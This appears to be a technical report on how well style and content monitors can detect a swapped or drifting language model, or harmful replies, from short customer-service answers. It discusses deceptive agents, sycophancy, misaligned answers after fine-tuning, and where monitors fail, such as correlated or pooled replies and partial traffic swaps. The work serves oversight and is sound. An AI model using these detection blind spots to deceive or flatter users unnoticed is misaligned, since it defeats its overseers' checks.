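An unknown replacement model causes a different error, because the company has to guess the true-positive rate. In the study of web content, changing which test examples were included lowered the measured rate from 90% to 73%, enough to change the estimated share of AI text by about 20%. If the monitor catches the real replacement less often than the models used for testing, the estimate will be too low.

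The best remedy for a low base rate is often to look where the behaviour is more common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a classifier to find cases of pregnancy and fetal harm in police reports of car crashes. At a base rate near 1 in 1,000, the paper treated the corrected count as meaningless unless the classifier almost never raised a false alarm. It therefore applied the correction only within a group of reports where the classifier found cases about a thousand times as often. A company could similarly examine the replies from one server, or from the hours after a software update, instead of correcting the flagged share for the whole service.

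## Can many short replies be pooled to make up for their brevity?

A service that sends 10,000 replies a day sends one about every nine seconds, so a monitor that cannot classify a reply on its own could collect many and classify them together. Kiefer and colleagues got better results when they joined several of a user's posts than when they used single posts. How much pooling helps depends on how much new evidence each additional reply adds.

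### Samples joined from fragments

Eder (2010), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested whether many short pieces can replace one long text, as when a poet has left only short poems. He built 8,192-word samples from randomly chosen pieces of each book, ranging from 4,096 pieces of two words to two pieces of 4,096 words. He then used Delta to guess each sample's author.

Pieces of every length gave acceptable results, though the longest did slightly worse than the shortest. This is probably because a single passage of 4,096 words may be mostly dialogue, while short pieces come from all over the book. About 205 replies of 40 words each would make a sample of the same total size.

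However, Eder's result for pieces of a novel may not apply to complete short texts such as epigrams and sonnets, which he warned compress their content and favour verbs over adjectives. A pool of 205 customer-service replies may also contain 205 greetings, which add length but no evidence if the company's prompt prescribes them.

A monitor can also pool replies without joining them, by scoring each one and averaging the scores. This way, a classifier trained on 40-word replies never has to score an 8,000-word text. For scores that add up over words, such as Mosteller and Wallace's log odds, both methods give the same verdict.

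### How many texts the best detector needs

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, calculated how many whole texts are enough for the best possible detector to tell human from machine text. Their argument applies to any two sources. It uses the total variation distance δ, the largest difference, across all possible properties, between the share of one source's texts that have a property and the share of the other's that do.

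Suppose 30% of a replacement model's replies have some property, compared with 20% of the original's, and no other property separates the two better. Then δ is 0.1, and on a single reply no detector's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by more than 10 percentage points. If half of the replies come from each model, the best possible detector is wrong 45% of the time, by the formula (1 − δ)/2 in *Who Wrote This?*.

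Pooling changes this as follows:

1. Let p be the share of the original's replies that have the property, so the replacement's share is p + δ.
2. Collect n independent replies from one source and count those with the property.
3. Attribute them to the replacement if their share is above the midpoint, p + δ/2.
4. By the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a count strays from its average, each kind of error has a probability of at most e^(−nδ²/2).
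5. The total variation distance between collections of n replies is therefore at least 1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2), which approaches 1 as n grows.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that (1/δ²) · ln(2/(1 − A)) texts are enough for an AUC of A, which is 369 replies when δ = 0.1 and A = 0.95. But the last step of their proof assumes that the best detector reaches an upper limit on the AUC, and for some pairs of sources it doesn't. The AUC is always at least (1 + D)/2, where D is the distance in step 5, which gives a safe number of (2/δ²) · ln(1/(1 − A)), or about 600 replies in the same example. Both formulas contain 1/δ², so halving δ, the distance between the sources, quadruples the number of texts, as under the square-root law.

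The argument also assumes that the texts are independent and that both sources' distributions are known, as *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out. A company may not know the replacement's distribution.

In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues gave a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one, and its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. This gain seems too large to come from pooling alone. Under the square-root law, doubling the text would raise the AUC only to 0.81, and reaching 0.97 would take about nine times as much text. One possible explanation is that some texts appeared in both training and test pairs, which would have let the classifier recognise individual texts.

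### Twenty-one replies at once

Janga and Zhan measured a true positive rate of 21.6% and a false positive rate of 4.9% for Binoculars at 50 tokens. These rates can be used to estimate how much pooling could help a weak monitor. If scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, the threshold lies 1.66 standard deviations above the mean for negatives and 0.79 above the mean for positives, so the means are 0.87 standard deviations apart for a single reply.

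By the square-root law, the average of n independent replies has a separation of 0.87√n. To catch 80% of changed batches with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the separation must be 3.09 + 0.84 = 3.93. Therefore

n = (3.93 / 0.87)² = 20.4

and the monitor needs 21 replies, or about 840 words. A single reply would give it a true-positive rate of only about 1% at the same false-positive rate.

The bound from the previous section is much more conservative. A separation of 0.87 corresponds to δ = 0.34, for which the safe version of the bound requires 53 replies to reach an AUC of 0.95, compared with eight under the normal model. The bound has to hold for any two sources and uses only a count of replies with one property, while the average uses each reply's full score.

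In practice, too, the monitor would need about 50 replies instead of 21 if it only counted those above the 4.9% threshold, because a reply just above the threshold would count as much as one far above it.

Averaging also reduces heavy tails. Binoculars' scores for human text had a skewness of up to 1.3 in absolute value, compared with 0 for a normal distribution. Averaging 21 independent scores reduces that to about 0.3, so a threshold that assumes a normal distribution is less likely to be badly wrong.

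### Replies that share a cause

If a promotion or delivery failure shifts the scores of a whole day's replies together, their average varies more than the calculation above assumes.

Suppose each score has variance σ² and any two scores have a correlation of r. The variance of their sum includes n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

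An average of m independent scores has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of replies:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, m approaches 1/r. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of replies is worth fewer than ten independent ones. The monitor needs 20.4, so it can never reach its target. Even with unlimited replies, it would catch only 37% of changed batches at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

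| Correlation between replies | Upper limit on the effective number | Replies needed for the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 21 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 26 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 34 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 108 |
| 0.05 | 20 | Impossible |
| 0.1 | 10 | Impossible |

So even a correlation too small to notice in a plot of the scores can remove most of the benefit of a large pool. *Who Wrote This?* makes the general point that adding text cannot make the best possible classifier worse, but does not necessarily bring the classifier's error towards zero.

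Chakraborty and colleagues extended their bound to texts that are dependent within groups but independent between them. Their proof works only if the dependence is weak compared with δ. For groups of ten texts and a δ of 0.1, the theorem applies only if the strength of the dependence is below about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ignoring correlation also causes false alarms, and the problem grows with the pool. If a developer sets the threshold as if 21 replies were independent, but their scores have a correlation of 0.1, the average has √3 times the expected standard deviation. The false-positive rate is then 3.7% instead of the intended 0.1%. With 100 replies it would be about 17%.

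A company can avoid the mistake by calibrating on whole batches. It would group its stored replies the same way the monitor will group new ones, average each batch and set the threshold from those averages. A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 batches, or about 21,000 replies in batches of 21. The batches must also cover many days, because batches from the same day share that day's peculiarities.

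Collecting the pooled replies over several days also helps with detection. If replies correlate at 0.1 within a day and not at all between days, 20 replies from each of three days reach the target, which no number of replies from a single day could do, but the company then learns of the change up to three days late.

### Forty one-word answers

A company that can send its own messages to the model has a better way to collect independent evidence. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models up to 96 everyday questions, such as "Name a color. Reply with one word only." Each model answered nearly every question eight times. Six answers served as reference and the other two as test answers, rotated so that every answer was tested.

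The table shows how often the method picked the exact model. Guessing would be right 1.1% of the time.

| Questions | One answer to each | Two answers to each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

Forty one-word answers contain as many words as the reply to Maria. Yet they identified one of 94 models far more reliably than Modarres and colleagues' classifier identified one of eight models from 50-word excerpts.

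The scoring rule multiplies estimated probabilities. For each test answer, a candidate model's estimated probability is

(number of times the model gave this answer + 0.1) / (number of reference answers + 0.1V)

where V is the number of different answers to that question from all models, plus one. The method adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and picks the model with the highest total. If one model gave an answer in five of its six reference samples and another never gave it, a single such answer favours the first by 5.1 to 0.1, or 51 to 1. The added 0.1 prevents one unexpected answer from ruling out a model completely.

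Fixed questions largely remove the sparsity that makes ordinary short replies weak evidence. A customer-service agent might never mention a smell in 10,000 replies, but the prompt "Name a smell" always produces one. Most models answer "lavender", but some answer "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, and tend to repeat that choice. Asking every model the same questions also keeps the topic the same.

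Having few answers per question still affects which scoring rule works best. On 40 answers, Parikh's rule was right 92% of the time. A rule that measured the distance between distributions of answers was right only 65% of the time, because one or two answers per question are too few to estimate a distribution. A rule that counted only matches with each model's most common answers reached 76%, because it ignored the less common answers that often distinguish a model.

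The choice of questions also matters. With two answers per question, ten questions selected for how well they separated the models gave 81.1% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. Asking 40 different questions once each also worked slightly better than asking 20 twice.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, makes the method less accurate. When Parikh tested 14 models with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. A prompt that introduced the model as "Ava, a friendly assistant" lowered it by 9 to 16 points. With 31 questions asked four times each, accuracy under these prompts was still 94% and 91%.

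The reference answers in that test came from models without a system prompt. A company monitoring its own agent could collect reference answers with its real prompt in place, and collect new ones whenever the prompt changes, which should avoid much of the loss. An agent whose instructions restrict it to banking may also refuse off-topic requests, such as naming a bird.

Parikh used the method on 96 endpoints, and 92 matched the model they claimed to serve. One that claimed to serve Llama 4 Maverick matched Gemma 4, gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three answers, and charged for exactly as many tokens as Gemma 4 would have used. Another was consistent with the claimed model running without its usual reasoning step, and the remaining two stayed unresolved. The method always picks one of the models on file, so it would identify a new model as the known one with the most similar answers.

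### Other questions and other tests

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), an earlier tool, needs fewer questions because its developers chose ones that provoke distinctive answers, such as "Who created you?" and harmful requests, which models refuse in different words. It identified which of 42 model versions was behind an application about 90% of the time with three questions and 95.3% of the time with eight, after which accuracy levelled off. The developers trained and tested it under many different system prompts, so these figures already reflect the difficulty that varied prompts add. With ordinary requests, such as summarising a paragraph, the tool could still reach about 90%, but it needed more of them.

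Pooling can reveal differences that are almost undetectable in single outputs. Cai and colleagues' classifiers did no better than chance at telling a model from its quantized copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared collections of outputs instead. They gave both versions the same 25 openings of Wikipedia passages and collected an average of ten continuations of each opening, at most 50 tokens long. Their test measures how often two continuations have the same token in the same position. If continuations from one version match each other more often than they match those from the other version, the versions probably differ.

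With 250 continuations from each version, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked copies, at a false-positive rate of 5%. It was much weaker against copies stored at 16-bit precision, which are closest to the original. A harder version of the test, which compared characters instead of tokens, detected every swap between different models except some within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

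The drawback of this sensitivity is that the test detects any change in the distribution of outputs, even when no one has replaced the model. Parikh cites a finding that the test wrongly rejected 67% of genuine models when a provider had added a hidden prompt. It also needs repeated answers to identical prompts, which customers do not supply.

IRIS, a third method, prompts models for random digits or coin flips, because their choices are biased in characteristic ways. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports that IRIS's accuracy on 17 commercial and open models rose from 68% with one eight-digit reply to 98% with 32 such replies. Longer sequences did not reliably help, because each digit depends on the ones before it, while separate replies are independent. Extra replies add nothing if the model always picks its most probable token, because they are all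 the same.

### When only some replies change

IRIS can also detect a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model, which is difficult for a monitor that averages scores. If the replacement writes a tenth of the replies, it moves the average a tenth as much, so the monitor needs 100 times as many replies. The earlier example would then require about 2,040 independent replies instead of 20.4, and the correlation between replies would have to be below 0.0005.

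Detection takes far fewer replies when some of them contain a telltale phrase. Suppose half of the replacement's replies contain a phrase that the original almost never writes. If the replacement handles a tenth of the traffic, 5% of all replies contain the phrase, and the chance of not seeing it in n replies is 0.95ⁿ. That chance falls below 20% at 32 replies. But the false-positive rate stays within 0.1% per batch of 32 only if the original writes the phrase in at most about one in 32,000 replies.

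The number of replies needed grows in proportion to 1/ε with such telltale replies and 1/ε² without them, where ε is the replacement's share of the traffic. For pairs of models that IRIS separated well, Zhang and colleagues found that the number grew at close to the 1/ε rate. At shares of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, it took roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 replies to reach an AUC of 0.95.

The full audit, which fixes its false-positive rate in advance, needed more replies. With 80 replies and a share of 30%, it detected the replacement 85% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. Those figures exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs, which were too similar, often because the two models belonged to the same family.

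### Testing while replies arrive

A monitor does not have to fix the number of replies in advance. It can use sequential testing, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, to update the evidence after each reply and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

In the Binoculars example, a reply that scores x standard deviations above the original model's mean has a log likelihood ratio of 0.87x − 0.38. The monitor adds up these values. Under Wald's rule, for a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a true-positive rate of 80%, it declares a change when the total reaches ln(0.8 / 0.001) = 6.7 and no change when the total falls to ln(0.2 / 0.999) = −1.6. If the model has changed, each reply adds an average of 0.38, and the test takes about 13 replies on average instead of 21, fewer if the evidence is strong and more if it is ambiguous.

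Repeating an ordinary test raises the chance of a false alarm. A service that sends 10,000 replies a day fills 476 batches of 21. If each batch has a 0.1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm each day is 38%. Recalculating the test after every new reply has the same problem, because random variation will eventually push the result past any fixed significance threshold.

One way to control this error is to treat evidence as winnings from a bet. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. If that hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the bettor's expected wealth never exceeds 1, and the chance that the actual wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often anyone checks. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential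 Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) applies this to updated models and rejects the hypothesis as soon as wealth reaches 1/α. To keep the false-alarm probability to at most 0.1%, the threshold is 1,000.

The monitor needs an accurate description of the original model's scores, but its guarantee does not depend on correctly guessing how the replacement writes. A poor guess leads to poor bets, which delay detection but do not increase false alarms.

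When a monitor runs for months, the running total becomes slow to detect a change. It falls by 0.38 per reply while the model stays the same, so after 1,000 normal replies a changed model would need about 1,000 more to bring the total back to zero. Page's cumulative sum test, published in 1954, solves this by resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. With an alarm threshold of ln(300,000) = 12.6, false alarms are on average at least 300,000 replies apart, which is a month at 10,000 replies a day. A complete change of model would trigger an alarm after about 33 replies on average, or five minutes at that rate.

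That result assumes that replies are independent and that the company has correctly predicted the replacement's scores. If scores correlate at 0.1 because all replies on the same day shift by the same amount, the total will tend to rise instead of fall on about one day in twelve, even though the model is unchanged. With thousands of replies on such a day, a false alarm is almost certain.

### A single bad reply

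Pooling detects a lasting change in a source, but it can hide a single bad reply. Suppose one reply scores five standard deviations above the original model's mean and the other 20 in its batch score exactly at the mean. A monitor that scored each reply separately would flag the outlier even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Pooled, the outlier raises the batch average by only 1.1 standard errors, far below the 3.09 needed to flag the batch at the same rate.

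Asking the model fixed questions does not help in this case, because the answers show which model is responding but not what it wrote to a particular customer.

How the company groups its replies also determines which changes it can find. If one of ten equally busy servers runs a different model, a monitor that pools all replies needs about 2,040 of them to reach the target in the earlier example. A monitor that pools each server's replies separately needs only 21 from the affected server, which will have sent that many by the time the whole service has sent about 210. Running separate pools means ten times as many tests for the same number of batches per server, so the company would have to accept more false alarms or set a stricter threshold.

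## What can a monitor of brief model replies be relied on to do?

The company might want its monitor to detect that a different model is answering customers, that the same model's behaviour has drifted, or that a particular reply is harmful. A style classifier can produce a score for each task, but the number of replies it can use per decision differs greatly between tasks.

### Three jobs

| | A different model | Drift in the same model | One harmful reply |
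|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of decision | A batch of replies from one server or one hour | A batch spread over several days, compared with a fixed reference | A single reply |
| Likely separation per reply | About 2.7 between developers, 0.6 between close relatives | About 0.5 after fine-tuning, 0.1 between small successive steps | About 0.6 to 1.2 in published tests, possibly zero |
| Base rate | Roughly one change per endpoint every 20 months | Unknown | 0.07% of answers in one test of open models |
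| Can replies be pooled? | Yes | Yes, if prompts and subjects stay comparable | No, except to estimate how common such replies are |

The base rate for a different model comes from the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found at 189 endpoints in a little over four months. That count includes every kind of change, so complete swaps must be rarer. But the researchers counted a change only when their test statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they will have missed small ones.

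*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study by Dickson of how often nine open models gave misaligned answers, such as hostile or harmful ones that nobody had asked for. The base rate was 0.07%, and it rose to 0.68% after the models were fine-tuned on insecure code. Both figures depend on the questions asked, and a customer-service agent may do better or worse.

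### A small Llama in place of a large one

Suppose a provider advertises Llama 3.1 70B but serves Llama 3.1 8B, which is much cheaper to run. Modarres and colleagues could tell these two models apart from one reply 61.4% of the time. The number of replies that a monitor needs follows in three steps:

1. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, accuracy is Φ(d/2), where d is the separation. Since Φ(0.2895) is 0.614, d is 0.579.
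2. To catch 80% of changed batches at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the batch average needs a separation of 3.93, as in the Binoculars example.
3. The number of independent replies is therefore (3.93 / 0.579)² = 46.1, or 47 in practice.

At 10,000 replies a day, the service sends 47 replies in about seven minutes. If the monitor judged each reply on its own, at the same false-positive rate, it would catch only 0.6% of the small model's replies. If 1 reply in 1,000 came from that model, more than 99% of the alarms would be false.

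A monitor needs more than 47 replies if each is only 40 words long. About 95% of the replies in this test had more than 50 words, and many were far longer. In the eight-model comparison, 50 words gave between a third and a half of the separation that a full reply gave. If that also holds for the two Llama models, the monitor needs between 185 and 415 replies.

Plain prose also contains fewer clues than a typical chat answer. When Modarres and colleagues removed the formatting and the first and last words of each reply, accuracy on this pair fell to 56.0%. At that accuracy, the monitor would need about 170 replies even at their original length.

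The task matters at least as much. Under the model of candidate scores, rewriting a supplied passage gave about a third as much separation as explaining something, so a monitor would need about eight times as many replies. A service whose agent mostly restates policy could need well over a thousand replies per decision.

Even so, a busy service can collect a few hundred replies in an hour. At 300 replies per batch, it would fill 33 batches a day, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean about one false alarm a month. Dependence between replies is a larger problem, because the monitor needs the equivalent of 185 to 415 independent replies. That is possible only if the correlation between their scores is below 0.5% for the lower figure, or below 0.25% for the upper.

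A switch between developers is much easier to detect. Sun and colleagues' results imply a separation of 2.7 for replies of at most 100 words, so detecting the switch would require only three replies. A monitor of brief replies can therefore be relied on to detect a complete switch to a clearly different model, and probably a switch to a close relative if the company has calibrated the monitor on whole batches from many days.

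### Drift without a change of model

According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), commercial tools for detecting drift have settled on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous measures, such as reply length, and the Population Stability Index for discrete ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The index adds up (p − q) · ln(p/q) over all categories, where p and q are a category's shares before and after. If the share of replies that open with an apology rises from 20% to 30%, the index is 0.054.

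Both statistics will also change if customers start asking about different things. *Creative Priming* (2026) reduces this problem by giving a model the same prompts before and after further training and collecting 64 replies to each. It then compares reply length, formatting and the overall distribution of function words. One training method, DARLING, made replies longer, doubled the use of lists and produced the largest shift in function words. A company could do the same with a fixed set of customer messages, though it would then be testing the model, not just reading its ordinary replies.

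A model can also drift within one conversation, without any change to its weights. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied this in 57 real coding sessions. They copied a session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models moved at least 0.3 points away from their usual assistant persona on a scale from 0 to 3.

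Ding and colleagues used a language model to judge the persona and checked its judgments against six features that a program can count or match: hedges such as "as an AI", expressive phrases such as "I love", commitment to a named choice, em dashes, paragraph breaks and length. The combination of features that varied most across 600 answers agreed with the judge about which answers had drifted. This is good evidence that persona drift affects style. But they used the features only to check the judge, so the results don't include an alarm threshold or a false-positive rate for single replies.

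*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured persona drift from models' internal activations instead of their text. It found drift most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while coding conversations mostly stayed stable. That seems to conflict with *ContextEcho*, but its sessions could run to thousands of steps, and the two studies measured drift differently. In both, the model's persona depended on the conversation, so a company should compare new replies with old ones from similar conversations.

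Fixed questions make small changes much easier to find. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends an endpoint 800 short requests at regular intervals and compares the distribution of its answers with a baseline. In controlled tests with hourly checks, the system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the first check after each change. It took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

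Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost with B3IT, which searches for prompts on which two or more next tokens are almost equally probable. A slight change to the model can change which of these tokens is most probable, so a single token of output is informative. B3IT costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the model's output.

Passive monitoring of style is much weaker. If a classifier is only 52% accurate on single replies, as with some neighbouring strengths of fine-tuning, it would need more than 1,500 independent replies by the calculation used for the Llama pair. The company can't rely on passive monitoring to find small changes unless it can keep everything else constant while it collects that many replies.

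### Deception and sycophancy in single replies

The clearest evidence that misbehaviour can affect style comes from a game described in *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), in which visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two GPT-4.1 agents about a fictional crime. One agent had instructions to tell the truth, and the other had permission to lie. The deceptive agent's replies averaged 71 words and the truthful agent's 75. The deceptive agent hedged in 30% of its replies, compared with 17% for the truthful agent, and asked three times as many questions.

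A simple classifier that used reply length, hedges, question marks and ellipses picked the deceptive agent in 75.6% of 415 games, compared with 56.6% for the players. But it had on average between five and six replies to compare, about 400 words in total, and it relied on exactly one agent having permission to lie. The result therefore doesn't give a false-positive rate for judging an agent on its own.

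If scores are normally distributed and replies independent, 75.6% accuracy implies a separation of about 0.6 per reply. That is almost the same as for the two Llama models, so an alarm on one reply would be about as unreliable. The difference may also come more from the agents' instructions than from lying. All the results come from one model in three scenarios.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is better studied. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad. They kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time, then asked again after stating the opposite preference. A reply counted as sycophantic if the model reversed its verdict. Sycophancy rates ranged from 5% to 56% across models.

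Detectors saw only the reply. The table gives their average AUC across five model families.

| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities under GPT-2 | 0.52 to 0.54 |
| Frequencies of words and character sequences | 0.60 to 0.61 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on the task | 0.70 |
| Two small language models, prompted without examples | 0.54 and 0.59 |

Results varied widely around these averages. RoBERTa-large reached 0.88 on Mistral models, while every detector performed close to chance on GPT-5.6 Luna. Training on replies from several families helped. A detector trained on nine open models reached 0.79 on the GPT family without training on any GPT replies.

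Under the normal model, a detector with an AUC of 0.79 would catch about 31% of sycophantic replies at a false-positive rate of 5%. The GPT models were sycophantic in 12% of these tests, and at that rate nearly half of the detector's alarms would be correct. If only 1 reply in 1,000 were sycophantic, as might happen when few customers state a preference, 0.6% of the alarms would be correct.

Neither study's main results show how accuracy depends on reply length. The replies in *RogueAI*, at 71 to 75 words, are the closest in length to the company's 40-word replies, and the separation in that study would probably be smaller if its replies were shorter. A monitor of style can't be relied on to flag a single brief reply as misbehaviour.

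### Does a change in style mean a change in behaviour?

A behavioural monitor that uses only style depends on two assumptions, either of which can be wrong: that bad behaviour changes the style, and that a changed style indicates a change in behaviour.

The reply to Maria offers to "arrange a replacement at no extra cost". If company policy requires a fee, the offer is a mistake, but its style is the same as when no fee applies. Harmful advice can be equally hard to recognise by style. Kaplan had a language model write safe financial advice in the same length and tone as a published set of risky advice, so that the two could be compared. A style classifier would find little difference between the two sets, although following the risky advice could cost people their savings.

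A model can easily have a fault without showing its obvious signs. Users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) recognised sycophancy by opening words such as "Perfect" and "Excellent". But when Jiang and colleagues told their models not to acknowledge the user's preference, many still changed their verdicts. Such words can also appear without sycophancy, since a friendly agent may say "Perfect" when a customer supplies an order number.

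Brief replies can reveal a change in a model's decisions even if its writing style stays the same. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether to accept the same scientific papers. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Changing the prompt moved either model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between the models stayed between 43 and 79 points. A handful of yes-or-no decisions would be enough to reveal this difference.

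The opposite error, an alarm without a harmful change, is probably more common. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise copied system prompts from a model's output. Their method had an AUC of 0.978 on one task with short structured answers, but adding one sentence asking for a formal tone reduced it to 0.547. By the same reasoning, a company that asks its agent to be more formal could trigger a style alarm on every batch.

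An added system prompt can also mislead identity tests other than Gao and colleagues' test of model equality. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, added system prompts to genuine models, the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* wrongly rejected 53% of them. A test based on which tools a model chooses rejected only 7%. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as different e-mail services, and records its choice. These percentages are rough because they come from only five models, but the difference between them is large.

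A hardware change can cause an alarm too. Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. At DeepInfra, almost every check of one model raised an alarm, probably because of ordinary variation in how the provider ran it.

A model's work can improve while its style drifts. In *ContextEcho*, models that continued the same coding task used tools more accurately after a long session than after filler, although their persona had drifted. Ding and colleagues attribute the improvement to the useful information in the session. In ordinary chat, the same sessions led models to give longer answers and break format instructions more often.

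An alarm from a style monitor is a reason to check whether the model, its prompt, its hardware or the questions customers ask have changed. It doesn't show that the agent is behaving badly, and the lack of an alarm is no evidence that the agent is behaving well.

### Why style is still worth monitoring

Measuring style takes little compute. A program can count contractions and words per sentence in every reply without calling another language model, and it can run on replies the company already stores.

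A style monitor also doesn't require a list of possible faults. A content monitor has to look for specific faults, and the company may not have thought of the one that occurs. Kaplan first tested fine-tuned models on seven kinds of behaviour. Two shifted clearly, although the overall score did not change. A content monitor that covered only the other five might have missed the problem. A style monitor might also have missed it, but its chances would not have depended on which behaviours the company chose to check.

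Style scores can also help the company decide which replies to read. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B writes some of the replies and the company has time to check 5% of all replies. With a separation of 0.58, checking the replies with the most unusual scores would cover about 14% of the small model's replies, nearly three times as many as checking at random. This helps find harmful replies only if the small model writes them or their style is unusual for some other reason.

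When the monitor flags a batch, the company can ask the model fixed questions like Parikh's, which cost only a few cents per endpoint. If the answers match those of the expected model, the company should check for a new prompt or a change in customers' questions before it suspects the provider.

### Classifiers that read the content

For many faults, one sentence is enough evidence if the classifier can interpret its meaning. A reply that promises a £500 refund contains the whole promise, whether it has 10 words or 400. Longer text would help a style classifier estimate the agent's writing habits, but it would add little evidence that the agent made this promise.

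In Kaplan's experiments, a language model classified replies accurately on clear questions. Llama 3.3 70B labelled each reply to a harmful request as a refusal or as compliance, and its labels matched the reviewers' on 71 of 72 replies. On questions about the monitored model's own behaviour, its labels matched theirs 96% of the time when the reply took a clear position. Medical advice was harder to judge. The classifier flagged 77% of subtly harmful answers and none of 200 correct ones.

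Even a monitor that wrongly flags none of 200 correct answers could have a true false-positive rate of 1.5%. At that rate, if 1 answer in 1,000 were harmful, only about 5% of its alarms would be right.

Monitors make more errors when the fault is less clear-cut. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that remember earlier conversations, compared a language-model judge of sycophancy with human labels on 50 replies, 31 of which were bad. The judge caught 81% of the bad replies with a precision of 83%. These figures imply that it also flagged 5 of the 19 acceptable replies, a false-positive rate of 26%. The precision was high because most of the replies were bad. If only 1 in 1,000 were bad, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.3%.

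Content classifiers may also need information that isn't in the reply, and better analysis of the reply can't fully make up for its absence. For example, identifying a free replacement as a mistake requires the company's policy and the customer's order. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the same verdict could be sincere from one model and sycophantic from another, depending on each model's answer when the user expressed no preference.

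Pooling replies also helps if the company wants to know how common a fault is. Suppose misaligned answers rise from 0.07% to 0.68%, as in Dickson's study. With a perfect classifier and 1,000 replies, the company would expect 0.7 such answers before the change and 6.8 after it. An alarm set to go off at five or more would catch the change 81% of the time, and would go off 0.08% of the time if nothing had changed. But a classifier that also flagged 1% of harmless replies would add about ten false positives to each count and hide most of the difference.

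Kaplan reduced the amount of data needed by asking the same questions before and after fine-tuning. With 30 questions, each worded six ways, the method could detect a drop of about 3 percentage points in a model's rate of acceptable answers when that rate was about 95%. For models with more variable answers, the smallest detectable change was about 6.5 to 11 points. Most of the noise came from the tested models' randomness, so more questions would help more than a better classifier.

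Even a good content classifier can judge only what the model writes under the conditions of the test. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, 75% of which was harmful. On one set of questions, the model then gave acceptable answers less often than it did after training on correct advice. The gap was about 1 point when the model reasoned before answering and 30 points when reasoning was switched off. A company that turns off reasoning to save money should therefore test the agent again and collect new reference replies for its style monitor.

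### How to test the monitor

A company can find out what its own monitor can do with the following procedure:

1. **Define one decision.** State the job, the number of replies per decision and how quickly the company needs to know. A monitor for single replies and a monitor for batches need separate tests.
2. **Use naturally short replies.** Have the original model and several plausible substitutes answer the same real customer messages, with the real prompt. Do not cut long answers down to 40 words.
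3. **Hold out tasks and prompts.** Test on subjects, prompt versions and days that the classifier has not seen in training. When Modarres and colleagues tested on sets of prompts that were absent from training, average accuracy fell from 81.4% to 75.5%, and on the hardest set it was 67.9%.
4. **Include harmless changes.** Add a rule about tone, change the mix of subjects and move the model to different hardware. Record how often each of these raises an alarm, because they will happen in use.
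5. **Set a threshold for each length.** Follow Janga and Zhan in calibrating on texts of similar length, but use whole batches if the monitor will judge batches.
6. **Fix the false-positive rate and report the true-positive rate.** Give both with confidence intervals, and give the true-positive rate separately for each substitute. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent clean batches without an alarm. With 300 replies per batch, that is 900,000 replies, or three months of traffic. A limit of 1% would take nine days.
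7. **Allow the monitor to abstain.** It should return no verdict when a batch is too small, when its replies are shorter than those in the test, or when the true-positive rate at that length is too low to be useful.
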